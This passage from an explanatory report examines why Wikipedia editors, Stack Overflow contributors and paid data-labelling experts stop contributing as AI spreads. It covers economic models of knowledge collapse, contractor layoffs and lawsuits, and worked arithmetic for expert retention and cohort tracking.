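| Viewed Wikipedia pages, excluding bots | March–August 2024 to same months of 2025 | −8% | Computing |
| Edited English articles (number of people per month) | around 2007 to 2025 | −69% | Reeves and colleagues |
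| Edited English articles (number of edits per month) | around 2007 to 2025 | −55% | Reeves and colleagues |

The two sources show opposite trends in edits because they start at different dates and cover different sites, but both show fewer people each doing more work. In the English figures, the average editor now makes about 44% more article edits a month than in 2007. On the pages where editors discuss articles, the remaining participants each write more than twice as much as before.

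Most of this change began long before ChatGPT, and Henner calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". But the foundation warns that fewer visits may lead to fewer volunteers, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. This is plausible, because many editors start as readers who notice a mistake, and Chinese Wikipedia's contributors did much less after the government blocked part of their audience. Editing may therefore fall some years after reading does, too late for studies of ChatGPT's first year or two to detect.

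### Two models of what people will still contribute

Economists disagree about whether AI will use up the human knowledge it learns from. In Gans's model, a contributor who sees a question can answer it or leave it to the next person. Answering takes effort but brings a personal reward, such as reputation. She also values having an answer, whoever writes it, and prefers to have it sooner.

When AI takes over the easiest questions, the next person becomes less likely to answer any question that remains. A contributor can then rely less on someone else to answer a question they skip, so they accept somewhat harder questions than before.

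Suppose an answer's existence is worth $50 to her, and each further delay reduces that value by 10%. Suppose also that the effort of answering, after subtracting her personal reward, is spread evenly from $0 to $100. Gans's formula then gives these results:

| AI answers questions that cost | She answers questions that cost | Share of all questions she would answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | $0 to $18.70 | 19% |
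| up to $10 | $10 to $23.00 | 13% |
| up to $30 | $30 to $34.80 | 5% |
| up to $50 | none | 0% |

The hardest question an expert will answer rises from $18.70 to $34.80, and people and AI together cover more questions than people did alone. Gans therefore thinks a shortage of training data is unlikely. But the expert also writes fewer answers as the AI improves, and eventually none. This does no harm in the model, because each question is separate and old answers never go out of date. In reality, programming languages and medical guidelines change, and somebody has to notice when they do.

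Gans recognises other ways the conclusion could fail. A site may close if it loses too many visitors, or contributors may lose their personal reward because fewer users are left to give them reputation points. They may also resent giving free answers to AI companies, as the protesters at Stack Overflow did. Paying contributors helps less than one might expect, because a fee also makes others more likely to answer, which gives each contributor more reason to wait.

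Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, people add to shared knowledge only as a by-product of solving their own problems. For example, a programmer studies a fault to repair her own system, and other people learn something general from her work. An AI that gives her a repair suited to her system leaves her better off today, but she studies less and so adds less to what everyone knows.

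Acemoglu and colleagues measure shared knowledge by its precision, X, which falls as the world changes. If people's efforts add E to it in one period, the precision in the next period is

1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + E))

where Σ² (sigma squared) is the speed of change. With Σ² = 0.1 and E = 5, knowledge stays steady at 5. If AI halves people's efforts, so that E = 2.5, it gradually settles at about 3.9.

But people's efforts would then fall further. In the model, studying one's own problem is useful only to someone with enough general knowledge to make sense of it, so a decline in shared knowledge discourages study, which reduces shared knowledge further. If effort responds strongly enough to its rewards and the AI's advice is accurate enough, shared knowledge eventually falls to zero. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help, but more accurate AI advice can make everyone worse off in the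 long run.

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, general knowledge can fall to zero only if the AI adds none of its own. When they let the AI generate useful data, some knowledge survives. AI agents have outperformed human researchers at fixing known failures in small AI models, which suggests that the second version is closer to the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite Lyu and colleagues as evidence that people write less on Wikipedia where ChatGPT is a good substitute, but that study's result on edits is too weak to support the claim.

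The key difference between the models is why people contribute. Gans's contributors care whether other people get an answer, so they have more reason to contribute when fewer others will. The people in Acemoglu and colleagues' model care only about their own problem, so they stop once AI has solved it. Stack Overflow needs both kinds of people. Those who ask questions mostly want to fix their own code, and many now ask a chatbot instead, so experts who would gladly help strangers have fewer questions to answer.

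Gans's account fits paid work better, because a developer can send experts the hard questions directly and pay them for the effort. The other model raises more concern about where future experts will come from. A junior doctor who lets AI interpret every heart trace may treat patients well but never learn enough to correct the AI, and offering higher fees later would not supply the missing skill.

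### Why paid experts leave

Some contractors leave because their projects end. In November 2025, according to press reports, Mercor abruptly ended a project for Meta that employed more than 5,000 contractors, then offered them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21. The tasks were mostly general, but a cardiologist who had turned down a hospital shift for a project would lose more if it were suddenly canceled.

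Contractors' good work can also put them out of a job if a company uses it to build a system that replaces them. *Wired* reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, which supplied people to rate Google's AI answers, had laid off more than 200 of them. Raters feared they were training their replacement, and documents suggested GlobalLogic was using their work to build a system that could rate answers automatically. The layoffs also came during a dispute over pay and working conditions, so automation may not have caused them. The same month, xAI laid off about 500 people who trained Grok, mostly generalists, and said it would hire many more specialists.

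Experts who expect good work to end their contract have a reason to work slowly or leave things out. A developer can weaken that reason by telling them what comes next, such as harder cases once the model has learned the routine ones, and by paying for a notice period. Suppose 50 cardiologists each work five hours a week at $150 an hour. Two weeks' notice pay costs $75,000. If it persuades 20 of them to return for the next project, and replacing each would have cost $4,000, the developer saves $80,000, which is $5,000 more than the notice cost. Notice may be fair to generalists who are cheap to replace, but the savings on replacements won't cover it.

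Disputes over pay and legal status also give contributors a reason to leave. Contractors sued Scale AI in December 2024 and January 2025, and Surge AI, another large data supplier, in May 2025, alleging that the companies had misclassified them as independent contractors and had not paid them everything they were owed. The legal question affects the whole industry. California law generally treats workers as employees unless the company can show, among other things, that it doesn't control how they work and that their work falls outside its usual business. A company that sells data labelling will struggle to show that labelling is outside its usual business.

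Regular hours, training and close supervision may help platforms keep experts, but they also make a contractor look more like an employee. A developer that relies on 20 specialists for most of its checking should probably employ them. Occasional reviewers, such as a professor who advises on three cases a year, can remain contractors.

Tedium can wear experts down even when pay and conditions are good. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* describes a 12-week project in 2025 to build a chatbot that advises university teachers. Eighteen teaching specialists, paid by the hour, typed just over 130 conversations with a simulated instructor, about seven each. One specialist could manage only two or three at a time because the simulated problems kept repeating, and looked for unusual ones to stay interested. The same specialist thought speaking would be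 easier to keep up than typing.

Rating the chatbot's answers was worse, because the specialists had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give a score and a reason for each. The task was so tedious that the developers soon took it over. A better design might show the expert only the disputed part of a conversation and the two or three criteria that matter there. The study did not follow the specialists long enough to show whether fatigue made any of them quit.

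The specialists also worried about what would happen to their knowledge. They trusted the project because colleagues at their own university ran it, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a for-profit company. Even in this project, the team created 1,000 artificial training conversations modeled on the specialists' own. The study recommends explaining such uses in the consent form and letting experts review the artificial examples. A company has even more reason to do both, because it has to earn the trust that the university already had.

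### What better retention is worth

Suppose a platform recruits 30 experts a month and 85% of its pool stays from each month to the next. The pool stops growing when the number of people who leave equals the number who join. At 200 experts, 15% is 30, so the pool settles there. If 90% stay, it settles at 300, because 10% of 300 is also 30. In general,

size of the pool = monthly recruits / share who leave each month

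Raising retention by five percentage points therefore makes the pool 50% larger. The platform could also reach 300 experts by recruiting 45 people a month and still losing 15%, but those experts would be less experienced.

| Recruits a month | Share who stay each month | Size of the pool | Experts who joined at least six months ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 85% | 200 | 75 |
| 45 | 85% | 300 | 113 |
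| 30 | 90% | 300 | 159 |

If finding and training a recruit costs $2,000, the 15 extra recruits cost $30,000 a month. The platform could instead spend that money on retention, up to $100 a month for each of its 300 experts, and have 46 more people with at least six months' experience. The benefit comes slowly, though. A pool of 200 experts whose retention rises from 85% to 90% grows to about 247 after six months and 272 after a year, so a manager who expects results within a quarter may give up too early.

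Zooniverse and Wikipedia lost most of their newcomers early, whereas the example assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. Suppose that half of each month's 30 recruits leave after their first month, and 5% of the others leave each month after that. The pool then settles at 330 people. Keeping 60% of newcomers instead of 50% would raise it to 390, while cutting later departures from 5% to 4% would raise it to 405. A platform should try whichever is cheaper. A friendly review of an expert's first rubric, or an early award like the one on German Wikipedia, might keep more newcomers, and steadier work might reduce later departures.

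### What to track

A platform should measure retention by cohort, grouping experts by the month they joined, because the overall figure can fall just because more people joined. In the pool of 330, about 91% of experts stay from one month to the next. If the platform recruits 90 people one month instead of 30, that figure drops to 85%, although neither newcomers nor established experts have become more likely to leave. A manager who sees only the overall figure might wrongly blame a new pay rate.

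The share of work done by the busiest tenth of experts shows how much output a few departures could remove. If a pool of 300 were as unequal as the average Zooniverse project, its 30 busiest experts would do 79% of the work. Losing ten of them could reduce output by about a quarter, even though retention would still be 97%. The platform should therefore also calculate what share of last month's work was done by people who are still active, and know who could take over from each of the busiest experts.

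Reasons for leaving are harder to collect, because people who quit in anger may not answer a survey and those who hope to return may be too polite to give their real reasons. Someone outside the project team could ask departing experts what changed, what nearly made them leave earlier, and whether they would come back. The platform should also count separately the experts it offered no work, or it may spend money on awards for people who wanted more hours. Experts who take a new job need an easy way to return, and those who object to how the developer uses their knowledge need an answer about that use.

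A platform can compare work quality by length of service to see whether experience is worth paying for. Suppose newcomers catch 60% of planted errors and experts with a year's service catch 80%. Practice may not explain the whole gap, since weaker experts may have left. The platform can check how many errors the experienced group caught in their own first month. If they already caught 75%, a year of practice added only five points, and better selection would help more than a higher retention rate. If experts' scores start to fall after a year, they may be tired of the task, and the platform should offer them a different one before they leave.
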